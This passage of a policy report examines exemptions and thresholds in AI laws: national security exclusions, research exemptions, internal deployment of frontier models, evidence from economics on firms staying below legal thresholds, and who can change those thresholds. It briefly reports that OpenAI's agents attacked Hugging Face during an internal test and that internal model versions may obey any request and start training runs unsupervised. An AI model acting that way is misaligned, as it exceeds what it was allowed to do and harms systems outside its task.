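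How the police used facial recognition is less clear. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, and that the authorities began criminal proceedings against the organisers. It does not say that police used the technology to identify or fine any marcher. Before the Budapest march, Euronews (2025) had reported doubts about whether the state had the technical means to monitor it. The law may have kept some people at home, but between 200,000 and 300,000 marched in Budapest, a record.

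In September 2025, three of the groups asked the Commission to take Hungary to court for breaking the AI Act (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have done so. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology of legal developments up to mid-August, lists no case under the Act.

Hungarian voters removed Orbán's government in April 2026. Nine days later, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 child protection law behind the Pride ban violated EU law. That judgment did not concern the AI Act. In June, prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers of both marches. The facial recognition rule was still in force later that month, when the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other groups asked parliament to restore the earlier limits.

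On 13 October parliament removed the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law by 139 votes to 51. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) does not mention facial recognition, so it is uncertain whether police have lost the wider power. Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw important gaps.

### Other uses, documented and feared

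The clearest examples of governments using national security to keep an algorithm secret come from outside the AI Act. Prabu and Wisniak describe two. Since 2017 Spain has used a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. The civil society group Civio asked for the program's source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia, which is not in the EU, gave the same reason for refusing to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services.

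Neither government relied on Article 2(3), but both applied the term "national security" to welfare administration. The Spanish case shows that a national court can reject such a claim, although Civio had to wait seven years.

France's intelligence services are more obvious beneficiaries. Since 2015 French law has let them run algorithms on large sets of communications data to look for terrorists, and a 2024 law added a trial of algorithms that look for foreign interference. These uses fit the exclusion much better than Hungary's did. The details are secret, so it is unknown whether these uses would have broken any rule in the Act without the exclusion.

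The French government justified using AI cameras to watch crowds at the 2024 Olympics on grounds of public security, and the Act's bans did not start until February 2025, after the Games. The cameras are therefore not an example of a government using the exclusion, although critics often cite them.

There is no well-documented case of a government using Article 2(3) to escape a duty. This is weaker evidence that none has done so than it would be for most exemptions, because a security service that relies on this clause doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas a company that claims to be exempt may have to defend its reasoning to a regulator.

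### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether.

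Vogiatzoglou finds this exclusion especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's founding achievement, has no general exception for national security. The lack of such an exception also limits the damage, because a European state that uses AI to violate someone's rights can still lose a case at the European Court of Human Rights, whether or not the AI treaty applies.

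The treaty contains a second concession that the AI Act does not. Countries must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" of its own. The United States, which took part in the talks as an observer, had pressed for a treaty that did not automatically bind the private sector, and it signed on the first day. This suggests a trade, and the choice probably made it easier for the United States to sign. As a result, the treaty does not guarantee any particular rule for the companies that develop most advanced AI.

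### Federal activity in SB 53

California's SB 53 has a much smaller exclusion for government. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military used a developer's model in a lawful cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would not have had to plan for that risk in its safety framework.

Article 2(3) exempts whole systems from the AI Act, whereas SB 53 exempts only one source of risk, lawful federal activity. A developer that sells to the military must still publish a framework, assess other catastrophic risks and report incidents. If it lost control of a model during a federal project and somebody died, it would apparently still have to report the incident, because the part of the incident definition covering such deaths does not mention catastrophic risk. Illegal federal activity is not exempt,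 though a company may be reluctant to report its largest customer to the state for breaking the law.

Nobody has said publicly who asked for this exclusion, and it may not have been a concession. Under the US constitution, a state has little power to regulate federal operations, so including them could have led to a lawsuit without giving California any real control. The federal government also had no vote on SB 53, whereas France and its allies were voting on a law that would otherwise have applied to their own security services.

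## What do research exemptions leave uncovered?

The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both exempt research. New York's exemption depends on who does the work. The EU's broadest exemption depends on what stage the work has reached, so a university that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties as a company. A company can be exempt in the EU if it builds a model purely for science.

### The EU's two exemptions

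Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts an AI system or model, along with its output, if it was built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* explains that the exemption fails if the developer built the system for something else, or if anyone puts it to another use. A biology laboratory that trains a model to study proteins and uses it for nothing else is exempt. A laboratory that analyses its data with a commercial chatbot is not using an exempt system, because under Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn AI researchers against assuming that they are exempt from the Act's duties.

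The word "sole" causes most of the difficulty. A team may honestly begin a project as research and see a product in it two years later, and the original intent is then hard to prove. A company could also present a commercial system as research to avoid the rules.

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity", even if entirely commercial, until the developer markets the system or model or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover the resulting product.

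The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a hospital tries out diagnostic software on current patients and doctors see the results, the trial probably falls under the Act. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* suggests that technical checks unrelated to the software's clinical purpose may still count as development. It also lists hypothetical ways a company might exploit the unclear boundary, such as running the system offshore or adding live data to a simulation.

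The AI Omnibus left both paragraphs unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the Commission promised to prioritise guidance on the two paragraphs because people had asked how to apply them, particularly those working on medicines and medical devices (European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*).

### New York's universities

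The amended RAISE Act exempts the Empire AI computing consortium and universities doing academic research, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. MultiState reports that earlier versions had a similar exemption for universities, and that it remained in the rewrite Governor Hochul negotiated.

The exemption probably relieves nobody of a duty today. The Act's threshold is 10^26 operations, which would cost about $111 million on H100s at $2 an hour. New York's 2025 budget gave Empire AI $90 million in capital grants for the whole project. The exemption could matter a good deal if computing gets much cheaper. Without it, a large university that crossed the compute threshold would have the full duties because of its revenue, as the University of California might under SB 53.

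The exemption depends on the type of institution. It covers a university however dangerous the research is, but does not cover an independent non-profit laboratory that does the same research.

### Did these exemptions win any support?

Nothing suggests that either law passed because of its research exemptions. The EU's official reason for its exemptions, given in Recital 25, is that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The recital doesn't identify who asked for them.

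New York's university exemption was in the bill before Governor Hochul negotiated her changes, so it can't have been a new concession to get her signature. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law, which has no university exemption. The sponsor may have fought to keep New York's exemption, or nobody may have objected to it.

### A university model that a company licenses

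Suppose a Dutch university trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12, or 1.9 × 10^23 operations, and costs about $210,000 at the same rental price. Because the model generates text and its training used more than 10^23 operations, the Commission would normally treat it as general-purpose.

While the university is training the model, Article 2(8) applies. Once its linguists start using the finished model only for research, Article 2(6) applies instead, and the university still has no duties under the Act. If its personnel office began using the model in 2028 to rank job applicants, research would no longer be the only purpose, and the university would have the duties for high-risk systems.

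Then a software company pays for a licence to build the model into a product. The university has supplied the model on the EU market, which makes the university the provider under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). It must keep technical documentation, give the company information about the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption doesn't apply, because the university is charging for the model. If the company had commissioned the model and released it under its own name, the company would be the provider.

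The university may find the documentation difficult because it was exempt when it trained the model and had no duty under the Act to keep records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation must describe the training process, the data, the computing power and the energy used.

The company has duties for the product it builds, and these are heavy only if the product is high-risk. Under the Commission's one-third rule for modified models, the company also becomes a provider of the model if its fine-tuning uses more than about 6.4 × 10^22 operations, which cost roughly $70,000.

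In New York, the same model would be about 500 times too small for the law to cover. If a New York university trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and licensed it to a company, the licensing would be hard to describe as academic research, so the university would probably have to publish a report on the model. But if a court accepted that description, the law might not impose a duty on anyone, because a company that only licenses a model has not trained it.

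### A company model used for six months before release

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by the research group METR that companies' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

Suppose an American company with $5 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco and Paris trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for six months before the company releases it. The table covers the case where the company planned the release from the start and has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

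| Step | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Follow a published safety framework; report critical safety incidents |
| Six months of internal use | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents | Review risks before using the model "extensively"; send the state regular summaries |
| Release | Detailed report on the model, documentation, training-data summary | Public transparency report |

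The EU duties that apply during training seem to contradict Article 2(8), which exempts development. In its guidelines, the Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and that the duties for general-purpose models apply from then on. It excludes failed experiments and runs done only for research when it counts a model's computation. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company could still argue, though none has yet, that Article 2(8) exempts everything it did before release.

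California's rules explicitly mention internal use, and New York's will from January 2027. But Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that neither law defines what it means to use a model "extensively", so it is unclear whether fifty engineers using a model every day for a month would count. Companies also set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A company could assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily and treat each change as minor, even if the model can do far more by March.

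### Does the AI Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

The EU column is fairly clear because the company plans to release the model. If it kept the model to itself permanently, its duties under the Act would be in dispute.

Pistillo's argument for coverage begins with AI systems rather than models. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union", even if it has no outside customer. The Act therefore applies to an internal coding assistant if the engineers in Paris use it. It may apply even if only the San Francisco office runs the system, as long as staff in Paris use its output.

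This part of the argument is persuasive, but it makes little difference by itself, because a coding assistant is not a high-risk system and the Act imposes almost no duties on a company that uses one. The duties to test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents are in the rules on models, which apply when a developer places a model on the market. Article 2(1) does not mention putting a model into service.

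Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to argue that the Act covers general models that companies use internally. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal model needs tools and permissions to be of much use, so nearly every important one would be part of a system. Kwon and Casper read the Act the same way. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, apply to companies' internal use of narrow AI but not of their most capable general models.

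Pistillo also sets out most of the good arguments on the other side. In ordinary language, a company that shows a model to nobody has not placed it on a market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also says that the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes", if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so it is a weak basis for a duty that the articles do not clearly impose. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* criticises the Commission's guidelines for quoting the rule about built-in models without explaining its limits.

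The Commission has taken a middle position. It says in its FAQ that a developer places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. How much internal use this covers depends largely on the meaning of "essential". Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei that AI wrote about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. A company that uses AI this much could hardly call its coding model inessential to its products. It could more easily argue that a model is inessential if the model only designs experiments for a future model, since no customer depends on that work yet.

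Pistillo leans towards the view that the Act covers internal models but calls the question open, which seems right. The Act probably covers an internal model that contributes heavily to a company's public products, at least if the company has staff in Europe who use it. It is much less likely to cover a model that a company uses only in the United States and only for research.

A company might also claim that using AI to develop better AI is "scientific research" under Article 2(6). Pistillo doubts this, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The EU's chemicals law makes a similar distinction. It defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it counts work to scale up production as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can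 study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not.

The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and under the EU's data protection law, scientific research includes privately funded work and technological development.

Even if the Act covers internal models, the Commission may learn little about them. Kwon and Casper note that under the code of practice, companies must submit detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents after they happened.

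### Does the case for exempting research fit frontier companies?

The case for exempting university research is strong, because scientists should not need a regulator's approval to ask a question. The Dutch university spent about $210,000 on computing, so hiring even one compliance officer would add substantially to the project's cost. Its model also falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk by a factor of about 50.

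The company's model took over 1,500 times as much computation, worth more than $300 million at the same prices. A safety team would be a small part of that budget. The model is not low-risk either, and it may be more dangerous before release than after. Kwon and Casper describe how companies use internal versions that comply with any request. They say companies may also let these versions run code, change experimental software or start training runs. The public gets a version with more safeguards and fewer permissions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release.

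Article 2(6) already protects a model that a company deliberately builds to behave badly for safety research, as long as the company uses it for nothing else. Academic freedom matters inside companies too, especially for this kind of research, but protecting it does not require exempting all development before release.

A better reason for exempting research is that developers abandon many experiments, and documenting each one fully would waste effort. Developers also can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. These points justify light duties early on, but they weaken once hundreds of employees rely on the finished model every day. Kwon and Casper compare AI with medicine, where companies must give the American regulator their trial plans before testing begins. The comparison is imperfect because drug trials involve patients, whereas a coding model normally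 affects only the company's own staff.

The AI Act's research exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), have no size limit to separate universities from companies. The Act does have such a limit for open-source models, which lose their exemption if they pose systemic risk.

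## Do companies change their behaviour to stay below a legal threshold?

A size threshold gives companies just below it a reason to stop growing and companies just above it a reason to shrink. The thresholds in AI laws are only a year or two old, but economists have measured this effect in older laws. Two of the best-studied are French labour law, which becomes much stricter once a firm has 50 employees, and an American audit rule for companies whose outside shareholders own stock worth at least $75 million.

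### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the labour ministry detailed reports. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used French data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what such duties cost. In most countries the number of firms falls steadily as size increases, but in France it bulges just below 50 employees and then drops sharply. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

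Garicano and colleagues used a model in which better managers run larger firms to estimate how costly the rules would have to be to produce this pattern. They concluded that the rules act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They based this mainly on firms well above the limit, which were scarcer than expected from the trend among smaller firms. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if French wages could fall freely. The tax estimate depends heavily on how quickly firms are assumed to lose efficiency as they grow, and other assumptions gave estimates from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent.

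Economists call an excess of firms just below a limit "bunching". To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the limit, then use the curve to predict how many firms should be near it. Here is an invented example with a limit at 50.

| Employees declared | Firms expected | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 48 | 104 | 110 | +6 |
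| 49 | 102 | 160 | +58 |
| 50 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 51 | 98 | 78 | −20 |
| 52 | 96 | 92 | −4 |
| 53 | 94 | 94 | 0 |

There are 64 more firms than expected below the limit and 64 fewer above it, so about 64 firms seem to have moved below it. The table can't identify them, because most of the 160 firms with 49 employees would have been that size anyway. It also can't show whether the 64 hired fewer people or just reported a lower number, but a second record, such as the payroll, could. If payroll records show about 102 firms with 49 employees and 100 with 50, the firms had the staff but didn't report them all.

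This is roughly what happened in France. Garicano and colleagues took their headcounts from tax returns, in which employers declare their own size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the headcounts from payroll declarations, where mistakes bring heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their staff jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the limit. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two.

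The false figures seem to have helped firms avoid legal duties. About 25 per cent of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council the following year or tried to elect one, compared with 60 per cent of those that declared just over 50. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that unions and employees relied on the declared figure because it was available online, while the headcount that determined firms' legal duties was hard to calculate and not public.

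Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting explained much, citing fines, prison sentences and more than 2,000 inspectors as deterrents. They also found that employees at firms near the limit worked longer hours and that these firms invested more per employee, which suggested that the firms were actually keeping their headcount down. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, a wrong headcount on a tax return carries no tax penalty and inspectors take little interest in it. False headcounts could also produce some of these findings. For example, a firm with 52 staff that declares 49 will appear to invest 6 per cent more per employee than it does.

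The payroll evidence is hard to rebut. Some French firms may well stop hiring at 49 employees, but far fewer than the tax returns suggest, so cost estimates that assume honest reporting are unreliable. Even a high cost would not make the rules a mistake. Garicano and colleagues wrote in a 2017 summary, *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, that the public benefits might more than justify it.

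### American companies near $75 million

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor vouch for them. It took effect in 2004 for companies whose public float (the market value of the shares that insiders don't own) was at least $75 million. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from it.

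*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above the limit with those just below it. It found that the rule made reported earnings more conservative, but was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. An earlier draft, cited by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), found that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance.

Such a comparison works only if the companies on each side of the threshold are otherwise alike, and they won't be if some chose their side. The textbook chapter *Regression discontinuity designs* gives the example of students who just miss a university's cut-off and retake the test, so that those just above it would include the most determined. Iliev noticed some bunching among the 301 companies in the sample, so he classified them by their float in 2002, before the limit was announced.

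Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied whether companies stayed under the $75 million limit to remain exempt. Their 2008 draft covers 1,291 companies between 2003 and 2005. It compares exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had already crossed the limit and could not easily go back, and compares both groups with similar companies before the law. After the law, exempt companies were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be under the limit a year later than the comparison predicted.

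The companies stayed below the threshold partly by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders. The threshold applied to their float on one day each year, the last business day of the second financial quarter. Exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter, which would tend to lower their share price around that day. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving their shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny.

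Some companies lowered their reported float without anyone selling a share. A 2016 study by Feng Gao, summarised in Dharmapala's *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (2023), found that companies likely to face high compliance costs did this by classifying more of their shares as belonging to insiders.

The overall effect was modest. Dharmapala collected the floats that companies reported from 1993 to 2015. After 2002, there were 151 more reports between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 predicted by a smooth curve, an excess of about 13 per cent. Dharmapala detected no bunching before the law and almost none from 2010 onwards. Dharmapala warns that a lack of bunching does not prove that compliance is cheap, because it could also mean that keeping the float down is expensive.

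Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu used bunching to estimate the rule's cost, and they summarise their results in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). For a company at the $75 million limit, they put the net cost at $122,000 a year, or 1.3 per cent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Their estimates are 10 to 70 per cent lower than earlier ones, partly because companies that answer surveys about regulation have a reason to exaggerate its cost. AI developers have the same incentive when they tell legislators what a safety law will cost them.

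### Would bunching show up among AI developers?

Dharmapala's curve predicted more than a thousand reports in the range just below the limit. The best-documented count of developers with the full duties under SB 53 is five, which is too few to fit a smooth curve. Counting models instead of companies would help a little, but many developers do not publish their training computation, and outsiders' estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is just below or just above a threshold.

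Few AI companies would limit their revenue to stay below the $500 million threshold in SB 53. A company that expects to earn $520 million this year would have to turn away more than $20 million in sales, and much more the next year if it is growing quickly. In return, it would not have to publish a safety framework or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Training computation is easier to adjust. A run planned at 1.05 × 10^26 operations needs a cut of only about 5 per cent to get below the 10^26 threshold, which would hardly affect the model's abilities. If AI developers bunch below any threshold, it is more likely to be this one. But a developer that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under SB 53, so a smaller run next time would avoid only the duties attached to the new model. Staying below the threshold is also harder for a developer planning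 a big jump between models. One that wants to go from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations would have to give up half of the planned run.

Reported computation could cluster just below the EU threshold even if actual computation did not. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30 per cent, so a developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 0.95 × 10^25, just under the threshold, either by mistake or deliberately. As with the French tax returns, an excess of reports just below the limit would not show whether the errors were deliberate.

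### Revenue and affiliates

SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, and French data suggest why this matters. Garicano and colleagues report that some French firms split themselves into several legal entities, each with fewer than 50 employees. The excess of firms with 49 employees is smaller when each group's subsidiaries are counted as one firm. It also appears among firms that belong to no group, so splitting can't explain all of it.

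Suppose a company with $900 million in revenue moves its model development into a subsidiary that earns $20 million. Its duties under SB 53 would stay the same, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. If it counted only the subsidiary's revenue, most of those duties would no longer apply.

The rule does not cover companies that are connected only by a contract. *More on SB 53* notes that size thresholds can favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to small, exempt suppliers. A bank with billions in revenue could pay an independent start-up to train a frontier model. The start-up would have only the lighter duties, and the bank would normally have none because it trained nothing. According to the essay, most large companies outside the AI industry will probably license models anyway, because building one is so difficult and expensive, so a company might make such an arrangement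 for reasons unrelated to the law.

### Capable models below the compute threshold

A compute threshold can also miss a capable model when no developer is trying to stay below it. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from worked answers that the larger one could produce only after training with far more compute.

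Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model with a trillion parameters. The developer uses it to generate 500 billion tokens of worked answers, which takes about 10^24 operations at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on these answers and 4.5 trillion tokens of other text. At six operations per parameter for each token, this training takes 9 × 10^23 operations.

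The small model's training computation is less than a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. The law's wording covers a model's own training and later modifications but does not mention writing the training data. The EU's estimate does include the computation used to write private training data, which roughly doubles the total to 1.9 × 10^24. That is a fifth of the EU threshold if the large model's own training is left out. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may be much more capable than you would expect from its training computation.

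SB 53 already covers the developer in this example because of its large model, but would not require the developer to publish anything about the small one. A different company that distilled the large model through a paid service might have no duties.

Another gap is that training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they write long chains of reasoning or make many attempts. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, but about 2 × 10^18, or 10,000 times as many, if it first writes 10 million tokens of reasoning and failed attempts. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason does count towards the threshold.

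The computation a model uses after release would be hard to count in advance, because users often decide how long the model works on a problem. A law could instead require developers to test models with generous amounts of computation, but it would first need a threshold based on training computation to decide which models they must test.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to build small models, which are cheaper and faster to run, and to have models reason for longer, which gives better answers. A capable model below the threshold is therefore evidence that the threshold measures ability poorly, not that its developer was avoiding the law.

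### Place of release

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a developer can avoid them by not offering the model there. It would then lose its European customers, and the model could still affect Europeans if someone elsewhere misused it. Not releasing a model in California would at most spare a developer the transparency report, because its other duties under SB 53 do not depend on release.

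Late European releases are weak evidence that companies are avoiding the AI Act. A company may be short of chips, still translating the product, or worried about privacy or competition law instead. Only its internal plans or a clear public statement would show which reason mattered.

### What would count as evidence of avoidance

Published figures aren't enough to establish whether AI developers have reduced a training run, held down revenue or changed a licence to escape a duty, but two open-weight models offer some clues. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 used only about a third of the EU threshold for computation, and a developer that was only trying to stay below the limit would have had no reason to stop so far short of it. Mistral Large 4 probably exceeded the threshold, yet Mistral chose a licence that appears to rule out the open-source exemption. Something other than the threshold probably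 decided both outcomes, but two models are too few to show how the industry behaves.

Better evidence would need a second record to check against what companies report, as it did in France. For computation, the closest equivalent to a payroll is the chip-hours that cloud companies bill or data centres log. Researchers could also compare the final size of each training run with the size planned before the law passed. For revenue, they would need audited accounts and a list of affiliates, which private companies seldom publish. The strongest evidence would be a company document that gives the threshold as the reason for a change of plans.

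Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether a company evaded a threshold. *Regression discontinuity designs* lists American companies that did not file the report on internal controls, although their float seems to have been well over the $75 million limit, in one case at $279 million. Some may have misunderstood the rule, and the float printed on the front of an annual report may come from a different date than the one the law used. An outsider's estimate of a model's training computation leaves much more room for error than these records do.

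The laws themselves will produce little data on whether companies change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. That evidence comes mainly from the companies the law covers, so a developer that stayed just below the compute threshold would be missing from it.

### Does revenue measure the right thing?

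Economists generally dislike thresholds like the one in SB 53, according to *More on SB 53*, because they impose different costs on companies that do the same thing. Revenue is also a poor guide to risk. The essay adds that a sudden increase in duties can discourage growth and leave large companies with fewer challengers. Its example is France's 50-employee threshold, but payroll records now suggest that many firms grew past 50 without reporting it, which weakens the example.

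Defenders of revenue thresholds reply that revenue measures a company's ability to comply. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. Gao and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Section 404 cost the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.5 per cent of its revenue, but could cost a small company nearly 3 per cent. Dharmapala (2016) notes in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* that a sharp limit may also be the best rule available when regulation is expensive to administer, even if some companies bunch below it.

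These are good arguments for exempting small manufacturers, but they apply poorly to AI developers. France saves a great deal of administration by exempting every firm with fewer than 50 employees, whereas California saves very little because few developers can afford to build a frontier model while earning less than $500 million. Revenue also doesn't measure what those developers can afford, because many of them are funded by investors.

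Spending on computation, which SB 1047 used, would be a better guide to both risk and ability to pay, as long as legislators lowered the dollar threshold as computing got cheaper.

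## Who can change an exemption after a law has passed?

An exemption is worth more to a company if nobody can soon take it away. Legislators therefore bargain over both a law's scope and who may revise that scope. A legislature can always amend its own law, and it can also let an agency adjust particular figures or definitions.

| Law or bill | Who can adjust its scope without a new law | What they can adjust | Use so far |
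|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The 10^25 threshold; the status of single models | None publicly known |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | Compute thresholds, but no dollar figure | Never in force |
| SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing; a state department gives yearly advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Attorney General | How a key definition applies | Hearing on draft rules set for October 2026 |
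| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | A Commerce Department official | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds, upwards only | Not passed |

### The European Commission

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a measure that alters details of an EU law without reopening the rest. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time, and either can block the change by objecting. An ordinary amendment takes longer. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though legislators were working to a deadline.

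The Commission could raise or lower the threshold. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they produce the same abilities with less computation. But the Act also defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a model like Mistral Large 4, probably trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

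The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. It can use this power for a small model that has learned from a much larger one, which a compute threshold would miss. Designating an open-source model also ends its exemption without affecting any other open model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

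The Commission does not appear to have used either power. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually appear there.

The governments also bargained over whether the AI Office must act on its suspicions. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes two drafts of the AI Omnibus that the Council discussed in early 2026. The first required the office to open proceedings against certain AI systems when it had a reasonable suspicion, while the second only allowed it to. If the office may ignore a suspected violation, it can in practice exempt a company without changing any threshold.

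### California

SB 1047's sponsors promoted the bill by pointing to the limits on the agency's power. Calvin stressed that no government agency could change the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) gave critics the same assurance about the $100 million floor for training, which it called "baked into the definition". The committee had just added the agency's power to update the compute threshold, so its assurance covered the part of the test that would stay fixed.

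The dollar floor limited the agency's power to cover more models. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half of peak speed, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the bill would have added only models between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26, because anything smaller would have cost less than $100 million. At $1.50 an hour, $100 million buys 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold would have added no models. The agency could still have exempted more developers by raising the threshold. It had more room to expand coverage of fine-tuning, where it could have cut the threshold of 3 × 10^25 by about two thirds before the $10 million floor made further cuts ineffective.

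The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Wiener removed this power in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes made to address opposition, but did not say who had asked for it. A fair argument for the change was that the Attorney General, who also enforces the law, could otherwise have decided whom it covered and then sued them.

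The Department of Technology now reviews the size definitions every year and sends its recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. If the department recommends a lower threshold by 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign the bill.

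SB 53 left one rule-making power that affects developers' duties. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then follow those instead. No agency can extend SB 53 to a developer it leaves out.

### Fixed or adjustable?

Developers have a good reason to want fixed limits, because they plan large training runs months ahead. A company that designs a run to use 9 × 10^25 operations needs to know whether the law will cover it when the run ends. Moving a threshold can also bring a whole class of companies under the law, so elected legislators should arguably make that decision. An agency might otherwise expand its own reach, or exempt more companies under pressure from the industry it regulates.

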